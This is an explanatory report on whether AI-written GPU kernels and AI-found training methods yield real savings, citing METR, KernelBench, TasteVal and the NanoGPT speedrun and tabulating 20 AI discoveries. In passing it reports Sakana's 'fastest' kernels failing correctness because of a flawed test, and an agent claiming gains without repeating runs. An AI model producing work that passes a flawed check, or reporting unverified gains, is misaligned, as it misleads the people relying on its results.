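In METR's tests, OpenAI's o3-mini reached an average speedup of 1.81 times, and taking the best kernel from any model raised the average to 2.01. These averages can't fall below 1, because METR kept the original program whenever every attempt was slower. METR also used a tolerance of 0.01 and started from plain PyTorch code, which makes large gains easier.

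The amount of searching made a large difference. The agents in the original KernelBench study cost less than a dollar per task and reached a speedup of only 1.05 times on METR's measure. Three of the same older models together reached 1.81 times with METR's agent, which cost up to $35 per task.

If a search costs C dollars, the chip costs h dollars an hour and the speedup is s, the search pays for itself only if the old program would have run for at least

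C ÷ [h × (1 − 1/s)] hours.

For example, a $30 search on a chip that costs $2.50 an hour breaks even after 27 hours at a speedup of 1.81 and after about 250 hours at a speedup of 1.05. METR also estimated 27 hours for o3-mini on an H100.

METR concluded that AI agents could help small projects but couldn't replace expert kernel engineers. Its agents never wrote anything as sophisticated as FlashAttention 2, and they failed when METR asked them to adapt it. Newer models have made that part of the result outdated.

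### Scores against expert kernels in 2026

D2K-Bench, published in October 2026 by researchers at Alibaba and two universities, has 26 tasks with 85 combinations of input sizes and settings. The expert kernels come from widely used open-source software such as FlashAttention and vLLM. Each AI agent had 350 turns to write, test and revise a kernel for Nvidia's B200. The table converts the published scores into speedups over the two baselines.

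| Author of the kernels | Speedup over plain PyTorch | Speedup over expert kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 42 | 1.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48 | 1.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23 | 0.56 |

All three models show very large speedups over PyTorch, but only GPT-6 Astra wrote faster kernels than the experts did. The other two models' kernels took about 1.7 to 1.8 times as long as the experts'. Two other models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, failed to produce a valid kernel on several tasks.

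In a second run, the agents also received a written explanation of the experts' designs, but not the code. GPT-6 Astra's kernels were then 1.43 times as fast as the experts', and Claude Opus 4.8's were 0.99 times as fast.

GPT-6 Astra's lead may be smaller against the best human-written kernels. The agents could tune their kernels to the input sizes used for scoring, while open-source kernels have to serve many users. AI companies also keep their fastest kernels secret, so outsiders can't use them as a baseline.

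A 2026 contest at the computing conference MLSys officially timed entries against FlashInfer, an expert-written library for running language models. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports a speedup of 1.71 times for an AI-written kernel that handles mixture-of-experts layers, in which each token uses only part of the model's weights.

*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports speedups of 1.12 to 29.68 times on five operations from the same contest. This range suggests that even an expert library is far better tuned for some operations than for others. People guided the AI in that work, and the kernels it wrote without help were slower.

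### What a report should state

A reader needs at least six facts to judge a speedup: the baseline, the hardware, the input sizes, the accuracy, the resources used by the search and the end-to-end saving. The table covers these facts for two of the more careful studies.

| What to state | METR, o3-mini | Li, Jiang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Plain PyTorch | Plain PyTorch and expert kernels |
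| Hardware | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B200 |
| Input sizes | One per task | At least two configurations per task |
| Accuracy | Errors up to 0.01 | A limit set for each task |
| Search cost | Up to 300 attempts per task, paid back after 27 hours of use | Up to 350 turns per task |
| End-to-end saving | Not measured | Not measured |

Even these studies leave the last row empty, because a benchmark doesn't measure savings on a real job. Only a company that deploys the kernel can measure those savings, and they can be far smaller than the speedup, as with Google's Gemini kernel.

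## Which algorithms have made AI models cheaper to train, and can automated search find more?

Each year, developers need several times less computing to train a model to a given level of ability. As researchers usually measure it, this progress comes from better training data, a few changes to model design, and better choices about how large a model to train on how much text, not from faster arithmetic. AI agents can now find improvements like these in small models, and on one set of tasks the best agent needed less computing than human experts did. But a change that helps a small model may do little for a large one, and nobody seems to have published an AI-found training method that worked in one of the largest models.

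### What counts as algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress as the fall over time in the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability. A faster kernel does the same operations in less time, so it saves money but doesn't count as algorithmic progress.

Training a language model takes roughly

6 × N × D operations,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 is the forward pass's two operations per weight and token, tripled to include the backward pass. A model with 1 billion weights that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

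Developers have found four main ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations:

- They changed the architecture, which is the design of the model's calculations. From 2017, the transformer replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary.
- They improved the data, for example by filtering out poor text or adding text written by other AI models.
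- They changed the training method, including the optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting the weights after each batch of text.
- They found a better balance between the size of the model and the amount of text.

### How fast is training getting cheaper?

In the latest estimate, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI gives a personal best guess that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Ho co-wrote in 2024, had put the factor at 3, which Genewein and colleagues use in their forecast. The older estimate covered only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, while the new one also covers post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and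 reason.

Researchers estimate the rate in two ways. In the simpler one, they pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with the least training compute at each date, and fit a line through them. If the best model needed 10²⁴ operations one year and 10²³ the next, the estimated rate is a factor of 10 per year. Few companies publish their training compute, so each line may be based on only a few models, and the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

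The other way is to fit a formula that relates a model's ability to its training compute and release date. The 2024 estimate relied mainly on this method. Its formula wrongly assumed that every company had equally good algorithms and data at any given time, which could make the estimate substantially too high or too low.

Some estimates are higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* draws trend lines for many levels of ability and takes a weighted average of their slopes. But "catch-up" progress is how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's abilities falls. The later model can learn from the earlier one's answers, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97 percent of a larger model's ability with about 3 percent of its training compute, but it needed the larger model to exist first. Distillation therefore reduces the compute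 needed for existing abilities much faster than for new ones.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against trusting estimates of algorithmic progress just because they agree. Three well-known estimates all give a 3- to 4-fold improvement per year, but two are for the cost of training and the third is for the cost of running a finished model. The post attributes the fall in running costs mostly to distillation.

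### What is a 1 percent saving worth?

The yearly rate gives a way to judge the savings from automated search. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a fractional saving of s is worth

365 × ln(1/(1 − s)) ÷ ln(g) days of progress,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 1 percent saving and a yearly factor of 3, that is 365 × 0.01005 ÷ 1.0986, or about 3.3 days.

| Yearly factor | Value of a 1% saving | Value of a 20% saving | 1% savings needed to match a year |
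|---|---|---|---|
| 2, low end of Ho's range | 5.3 days | 118 days | 69 |
| 3, the 2024 estimate | 3.3 days | 74 days | 109 |
| 10, the current estimate | 1.6 days | 35 days | 229 |
| 50, high end of the range | 0.9 days | 21 days | 389 |

Google's 1 percent saving on training Gemini is therefore equivalent to about a day and a half of ordinary progress at the current estimate. To match a full year, an AI would have to find 229 compounding savings of that size. Kernel savings add to algorithmic progress rather than replace it, so the table compares only their sizes.

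### Two changes explain most of the gain

A tenfold efficiency gain each year is hard to reconcile with how little models seem to have changed. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Both are transformers, and Ho doubts that the differences in their design could account for so large a gain.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gains to particular innovations. They started from the 2024 estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They first ran ablations, removing or replacing the optimizer and several other components of a small transformer one at a time, and compared how much computing each version needed to predict unseen text equally well.

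Most of the components gave a gain of less than 2 times. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching from an LSTM, predicts a total of 21.7 times, but the combination achieved only 7.9 times because the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for innovations that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, such as better data, raises the total to about 76 times. That left a factor of about 290 unaccounted for.

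They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and found that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly high error rate, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. But the newer components helped about equally at every size they tested.

The other gain that depends on scale came from changing the balance between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most of any extra computing on a larger model. With 100 times the computing, their rule makes the model about 29 times as large but uses only about 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that both should grow by a factor of 10. The two rules give similar results for small models and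 differ more as models grow.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. The gains multiply, so the last column gives each gain's share of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
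| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

For a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain would be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of hardware improvement if hardware doubled every two years.

The yearly rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which older design is used for comparison. A mixture-of-experts transformer, which uses only some of its weights for each token, needs about half as much computing as an ordinary transformer at any size. If developers keep training this design with 4.1 times as much computing each year, as they have done on average, its advantage over an LSTM grows by 63 percent a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2. Measuring against the LSTM would therefore show rapid algorithmic progress even in years when nobody invented a new algorithm.

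### Why searching on small models can go wrong

An automated search has to test many candidates, so each test must be cheap. Suppose an Nvidia H100 runs at 40 percent of its rated speed and costs $2.50 an hour. A training run of 10¹⁶ operations takes about 25 seconds, and a thousand such runs cost about $18. A run of 10²² operations takes about 7,000 hours, and a thousand of those cost about $18 million.

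The cheap tests can pick the wrong winner. Suppose change A makes training 1.5 times as efficient at every scale. Change B makes it 0.8 times as efficient at 10¹⁶ operations, which is a loss, but its effect grows as the 0.1 power of the computing:

| Operations in the training run | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.5 | 2.0 |
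| 10²² | 1.5 | 3.2 |

A search that tests both at 10¹⁶ operations would keep A and discard B, although B is more than twice as good at 10²². B has a crossover point, as a multiplication scheme does. A developer can check Strassen's algorithm by timing a single large multiplication, but has to train a large model to see B's benefit directly.

Small tests can also make a change look better than it is. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Leading experts were misled this way when they derived Kaplan's rule. Later researchers traced the error partly to the study's small models and partly to leaving some of the weights out of the count.

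A search could test its best candidates at several sizes and extrapolate the trend, but small errors in the trend become large errors in the prediction. If the measured exponent is off by 0.05, the predicted gain at 100,000 times the compute will be off by a factor of about 1.8.

The same problem affects Gundlach and colleagues' own result. Ho objects that they trained LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ operations and then extrapolated the trend by about five orders of magnitude, and that they did no experiments on data. Models also became more capable in the year before Ho's post without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

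### How much came from better data?

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data directly by training small models on different combinations of training recipe and text collection. They used one published recipe and one public collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

With 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data made training 12 times as efficient as the oldest, while the newest recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both made training about 15 times as efficient over six years, or 1.57 times per year. That is about a third of the 44 times expected from multiplying the two gains, so here too the improvements overlapped when measured in computing.

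A factor of 1.57 a year is far below Ho's factor of 10, and scale may be part of the reason. Patel and Han say that many changes to model design do little for small models but stop large training runs from breaking down. They also expect carefully filtering data to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poorer text. Their models had no post-training, and they didn't test AI-written training data.

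If data matters this much, automated search may have more to find than the history of architectures suggests. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, observes that many past improvements in data are the kind an automated researcher could find by filtering the text differently, training a model and checking whether it improves. However, most of the newer collections are better selections from the same stock of web pages, which limits what filtering can add.

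### AI agents and the NanoGPT speedrun

The best-known public contest in efficient training is the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed error rate as quickly as they can on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. Only four of the 77 records were credited to an AI agent, each jointly with a person.

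Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a much larger test of agents working alone. The company ran 18 AI models 153 times on a version of the contest that counts training steps. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry needed 2,600. They had no internet access, so they couldn't look up that entry. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times and beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts.

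Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps, which closed 82 percent of the gap to the human entry. Claude Opus 5 closed 54 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 36 percent. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day, then took about a week to save another 284. The score counts steps rather than seconds, so it doesn't show how much time the new recipes save.

None of the agents found a fundamentally new method. They mostly had similar ideas, and the better models got better results by testing them more carefully. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad run, or rejected it when their own code had crashed. The best ones repeated tests that gave borderline results and dropped earlier changes that had stopped helping. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that made results worse separately but improved them together.

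METR (2026) judged a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, mainly because of its result on a low-budget version of the speedrun. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

Better models also help people who work with them. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model a little further). Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The trial was small, and it compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with having no AI.

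### What happens in an open-ended search

Agents in the speedrun start from a good recipe. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent had more freedom to redesign a model for classifying small images. It raised the model's accuracy by about 27 percentage points over many rounds of experiments.

About four-fifths of that gain came from the first change the agent kept, adding a feedforward layer to each block of the model. Transformers have had such layers since 2017, so the agent mostly repaired an obvious gap in its starting point. The later changes were much smaller. Progress recovered for a while when the agent gained access to research papers, and again when it moved to a larger scale. In the last phase, its productivity fell to 12 percent as it kept trying variations on one design.

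Automated searches often look impressive at first because they start from a weak training recipe, which leaves large, well-known improvements to find. Developers of leading models have already made those improvements. Tests of kernels have the same problem when the baseline is plain PyTorch code.

### Choosing experiments better than experts

A search for training methods uses most of its computing on experiments, so an agent that chooses better experiments gets more out of the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight new research tasks, including selecting training data and training language models. The AI under test only proposes experiments and interprets the results. A second AI, the same in every run, writes and runs the code on a single H100, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time.

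Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts tried each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the baseline. An AI's score is the chip time the expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the chip time the AI needed. If the expert used 40 hours of chip time and the AI used 20, the score is 2.

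Claude Opus 5.5 had an average score of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including salary. The score measures the saving on the research, not how much cheaper the resulting models were to train.

The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Recent models therefore reach the experts' level much sooner than their predecessors did, but the quality of the models' final results, measured against the experts', has doubled every 14.6 months and shows no sign of speeding up.

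To see how original the work was, Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Some only tuned a known recipe. Others combined known methods or changed part of one, and these were more common among the more efficient runs. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and a further check of about 1,600 experiments from the best runs found none either. But the human experts didn't invent any in their submissions, so the lack of new components may be due as much to the 40-hour length of the projects as to the limits of AI.

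The tests are also small. An H100 running at its full rated speed for 16-bit numbers can do about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations in 40 hours. Even if an agent used all 40 hours for one training run, that run would use only about a ninetieth of the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate that scale-dependent changes made up 88 percent of the gain. TasteVal can show that an AI is good at finding improvements for small models, but not whether those improvements last as models grow.

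### Research without a score

Each TasteVal task comes with a fast, reliable score, which developers of large models rarely have. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore hid the score on four of the tasks, leaving Claude Opus 5.0 to work out how to measure progress. Its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the experts had been able to see the score. With only four tasks, the drop could also be due to chance.

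The older Claude Opus 4.5 lost a similar share of its efficiency on the same four tasks, falling from 0.14 times the experts' to about 0.06 times. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that it expected to resemble the hidden one. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its scores on that data often predicted its real scores poorly.

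In the speedrun, the best agents did better by testing the same ideas repeatedly. They could do so because every experiment produced a number that showed whether the last change had helped. An agent that relies on a poor test of its own may keep changes that don't improve the real score.

Judgment is a weakness of AI models even when a score is available. The strongest human experts in TasteVal first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same training run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, so some of the improvements it measured could have been due to chance.

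### Has an AI-found training method worked at full scale?

Nobody seems to have published a case where automated search found an optimizer or data mix that was then used to train a model like Gemini. Google did train Gemini with a matrix multiplication kernel that AlphaEvolve found, but a kernel doesn't change what the model learns. Engineers can time a kernel on full-sized matrices in minutes and know how much training time it will save. They can't be certain of the value of a new optimizer or data mix until a large training run is over.

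One method from the speedrun has passed this test, but people found it. Muon, an optimizer invented for the contest in 2024, later helped train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights. So a search on small models can find something that works at a much larger scale. Prime Intellect is not confident that the methods its agents found would work on larger models, and doesn't report trying them on one.

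AI companies may have better evidence that they keep secret. Anthropic gave METR access to internal information about how much AI speeds up its research for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors. A company would also want to hide a training method that made large models much cheaper to train, so the lack of published cases is only weak evidence that none exist.

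## How likely is the next AI-found algorithm to give a practical gain?

The chance of a practical gain depends mostly on what the search tried to improve. Of 20 well-known AI discoveries, companies have put into use five of the nine from searches for lower running time or cost, one of the four from searches for fewer operations, and none of the seven from searches for a better growth rate. But 20 cases taken from announcements can't establish the true rates, and those rates may change because AI is also making new algorithms much cheaper to program.

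### Twenty discoveries and four stages

The table shows which of the four stages toward a real saving each discovery has passed. "No" means the evidence suggests the discovery has not passed that stage, and "unknown" means nobody appears to have published an answer.

| Discovery | Correct | Better on real inputs | In use | Whole job cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scored on growth rate** | | | | |
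| OpenAI, 3-SAT | Yes | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, multiplying whole numbers | Yes | No | No | No |
| AlphaEvolve, August 2026 bound on ω | Yes | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, matrix multiplication in n^2.25 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI, Fourier transform | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI, linear programming | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 3SUM | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
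| **Scored on operation count** | | | | |
| AlphaTensor, 47 multiplications | Yes | No | No | No |
| AlphaEvolve, 48 multiplications | Yes | No | No | No |
| RXTX | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| AlphaDev, sorting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| **Scored on time or cost** | | | | |
| AlphaTensor, timed schemes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google, job scheduling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
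| Google, Gemini kernel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, FlashAttention kernel | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google, Spanner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Meta, Andromeda kernels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 kernels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia, attention kernel | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sakana, fastest original kernels | No | No | No | No |

The next table counts the discoveries known to have passed each stage. The last column gives the lowest and highest possible share that made the whole job more efficient, depending on the unknown outcomes.

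| Score | Correct | Better on real inputs | In use | Whole job cheaper | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 to 57% |
| Operation count | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 to 50% |
| Time or cost | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 44 to 89% |

The eight out of nine in the second column is unsurprising, because a search scored on running time keeps only programs that run faster in its test. Anything it finds should pass that stage unless the test is flawed, as Sakana's was. The other two groups were not filtered this way.

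These rates also depend on how discoveries are grouped and counted. AlphaDev's score combined instruction counts with running time, so AlphaDev could go in either of two groups. AlphaEvolve set records for 14 matrix shapes, but the table includes only the famous 4-by-4 scheme. Adding the other 13, none of which seems to be in use, would reduce the share of operation-count discoveries in use from 25 percent to 6 percent.

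### The missing failures

Calculating a success rate requires a count of attempts, which companies rarely publish. Novikov and colleagues are a partial exception. They tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent. Many of the matched results are probably the best possible. If half of them are, AlphaEvolve beat the record on about 32 percent of the problems where the record could be beaten.

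But a new record isn't necessarily useful. One record was an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere, up from 592. The matrix multiplication records, which Novikov and colleagues counted separately, were also small improvements. AlphaEvolve removed between 1.3 and 4.5 percent of the multiplications across the 14 matrix shapes, with a median of 2.2 percent.

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for the October 2026 release and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That is progress on about 9 percent of the problems, many of which are unrelated to algorithms. By late November the collection had grown to 375 groups, and about 42 percent of the main results had computer-checked proofs, according to 凤凰网科技's *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026).

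OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, but that average leaves out the problems on which the model made no progress. If those also took three hours each, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing per success.

OpenAI's earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presented ten solutions. OpenAI said each had cost less than $2,000. Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. At the October success rate, each solution would cost about $21,500.

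For production gains, even the number of attempts is unreported. Google's 2025 paper describes four engineering problems, and AlphaEvolve improved the code or design for all four. If Google tried others, the paper doesn't mention them. The 2026 update from Novikov and colleagues is explicitly a collection of the "most significant impact to date" and reports no failures.

### What 20 cases can establish

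Suppose someone starts out thinking that every success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. By Bayes' rule, after seeing s successes in n cases, their average estimate of the rate should be

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

The table applies this to the share of discoveries in use, counting the unknowns as failures. The true rate has a 95 percent chance of being in the range shown, if the starting assumption is reasonable and the cases are a random sample.

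| Score | In use | Estimated rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 0 of 7 | 11% | 0.3 to 37% |
| Operation count | 1 of 4 | 33% | 5 to 72% |
| Time or cost | 5 of 9 | 55% | 26 to 81% |

Even under these generous assumptions, the ranges are very wide. The 11 percent estimate for growth rates comes almost entirely from the starting assumption, since none of the seven discoveries is known to be in use. The cases also aren't independent, because five of the nine in the last group come from Google.

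Selective publication could matter more than the small sample, and outsiders can't measure how much it biases the results. Among announced searches, the odds of deployment are 5 to 4. If companies are ten times as likely to announce a search that led to a deployed program as one that didn't, the odds among all searches are 5 to 40, a deployment rate of 11 percent. If they are three times as likely, the rate is 29 percent.

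Despite the bias, the rate among past announcements can be used to judge the next one, since it has probably passed a similar filter. But estimating how much a company will save by starting 100 searches requires the rate among all searches, which could be far lower.

The table is better evidence for how the groups rank. Under the same assumptions, there is about a 99 percent chance that discoveries scored on time or cost go into use more often than those scored on growth rates. Selective publication could also explain part of that gap, because researchers publish growth-rate records whether or not anyone can use them, while companies have little reason to announce kernels they abandoned.

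### Famous problems are rarely the expensive ones

The next record may bring little practical gain, partly because researchers choose problems for their fame. OpenAI picked its ten advances from problems on which nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade. A hard problem can stay open that long and still matter little in practice because existing programs are good enough.

Theorists also value results for what they rule out. For example, the 10⁻³⁶ improvement for the traveling salesman problem ruled out a limit of 50 percent, which *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) calls a "pretty number".

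Such records can save almost no computing time. Big O Speedrun ranks algorithms by growth rate and doesn't list running times. In one of its 2026 entries, finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points, AI reduced the number of steps from n³ to n^2.99942. On a network with a million points, that saves 0.8 percent of the steps if the constant factors are equal.

A quick way to screen a growth-rate record is to calculate how large the new algorithm's constant factor can be before it loses its advantage at a realistic input size. On a list of a million numbers, the latest 3SUM algorithm beats the standard method only if its constant factor is less than 1.7 times as large. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the n^2.25 multiplication method would beat Strassen's algorithm with a constant factor up to about 170 times as large, so this test alone doesn't rule it out.

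In code-breaking, a new algorithm can have a much larger constant factor and still be faster in practice. Vitalik Buterin mentions a rumored attack on elliptic curves, which protect many internet connections and cryptocurrencies, that would take about n^(1/3) steps. The best general attack on ordinary computers takes about n^(1/2), and n is typically about 2^256. The rumored attack could therefore have a constant factor about 7 trillion times as large as the existing attack's and still match its speed. Buterin thinks that if the rumor is true, attackers could break some current systems in practice, though at very high cost.

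A search that counts the right operations can also lead directly to a fast program. Hoefler (2026), in *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*, looked for the most efficient way to multiply matrices of 64-bit numbers on chips built for much shorter ones. The method replaces each number with its remainders after division by several smaller numbers, multiplies matrices of remainders, and reconstructs the answer. Hoefler's search minimized the number of short-format matrix products, which these chips compute very quickly.

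The resulting programs ran up to 83 times as fast as the built-in 64-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's B300. The baseline was slow because that chip has very little 64-bit hardware, and Hoefler doesn't present the method as an AI discovery. But the result shows why the low rate of practical gains from reducing operation counts may not apply to a search that counts the operations that take up most of the time.

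### What changes when programming is cheap

How often past algorithms gave a practical gain depended partly on what programmers cost. If a company spends S dollars a year on an operation, a new program that saves a fraction s of that is worth writing when S × s is more than the cost of writing it. This assumes the program lasts a year before new chips replace the old ones.

Suppose an expert needs eight weeks, at $10,000 a week, to write and test a program that cuts the cost of an operation by 5 percent. To recover that $80,000 within a year, the company must be spending at least $1.6 million a year on the operation. If an AI can write and test the program for $2,000, the threshold falls to $40,000. Many more operations would then be worth improving, and a scheme that helps on only one chip and a few matrix shapes could still pay for itself. FalconGEMM already generates such specialized programs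 automatically.

Easier programming helps only when the lack of a program is the obstacle. RXTX is a good candidate, because it already beats a standard library and each chip needs its own version. AI could also write the missing programs for the four growth-rate discoveries marked "unknown" and test whether any are fast. It can't make the 3-SAT algorithm practical, because that algorithm only does exhaustive search on any formula that fits in a computer.

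Forecasters' recent record is another reason not to rely on past rates. Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

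Programming forecasts were also too low. Todd expected a score of 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but models reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. Superforecasters, who have the best track records in predicting world events, did worse than AI experts. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

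The record on the economy is more mixed. AI companies' revenue grew faster than superforecasters expected, but Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for 2026 may be too high.

Todd's evidence mainly suggests there will be more discoveries. Of the 20 in the table, 19 are already correct, so better mathematical ability can't raise the share of correct ones much. Many more drop out at the later stages, where programming skill helps but input sizes and memory speed also set limits. The underestimates are therefore a good reason to expect more and better kernels, but a weaker reason to expect theoretical records to become useful.

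Timings would help show whether past rates are a reasonable guide. They will look like one if AI agents program the n^2.25 matrix method and the new Fourier transform for current chips and find that they beat existing methods only on inputs far larger than normal. Past rates will look too low if Nvidia's standard library or a commercial optimization solver adopts an AI-found algorithm that began as a theoretical record. A company could provide even better evidence by publishing every search it ran in a year, including the ones that saved nothing.

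### An estimate for the next announcement

Imagine that a company announces an AI-written attention kernel that is 1.3 times as fast as a well-tuned library, but doesn't say whether it is using the kernel. The expected saving for a service that could use it is

chance of deployment × share of total cost affected × saving on that share.

A kernel that is 1.3 times as fast takes 23 percent less time. Suppose attention makes up 15 percent of the cost of running the service. Deploying the kernel would then save 0.15 × 0.23, or about 3.5 percent of the total. The chance of deployment is about 55 percent, according to the table of estimated rates, and the company saves nothing if it doesn't deploy the kernel, so the expected saving is 0.55 × 3.5, or 1.9 percent.

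Each of the three numbers is uncertain. With a 26 percent chance of deployment, a 5 percent share and a 10 percent saving, the result is 0.1 percent. With 81, 25 and 25 percent, it is 5 percent.

The same calculation works for other kinds of announcement. In the table, matrix multiplication is assumed to make up 60 percent of the compute. For the scheme with 2 percent fewer multiplications, extra additions are also assumed to cancel half of the saving.

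| Announcement | Chance of deployment | Share of cost | Saving on that share | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention kernel, 1.3 times as fast | 55% | 15% | 23% | 1.9% |
| Scheme with 2% fewer multiplications | 33% | 60% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Matrix multiplication record with a better growth rate | 1% | 60% | 50% | 0.3% |

The 1 percent in the last row is a judgment. Using the 11 percent from the earlier table would raise the expected saving to 3.3 percent, more than for the attention kernel. Seven cases aren't enough to tell 1 percent from 11. The better evidence for the lower figure is that researchers have set records of this kind since 1990, and nobody is known to have turned one into a program that people use.

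## Could automated algorithm search keep speeding itself up?

Automated algorithm search might keep speeding itself up, but the evidence doesn't settle the question. Rough figures for 2026 suggest that a 1 percent gain in AI software leads to a total gain of 1 to 3 percent, including the later gains it makes possible. Under one plausible change to the assumptions, the total gain has no limit. The answer also depends on the kind of improvement. Faster kernels can't keep the speedup going for long because every chip has a top speed, but better training methods might, if AI can find them without ever larger experiments.

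### The feedback ratio

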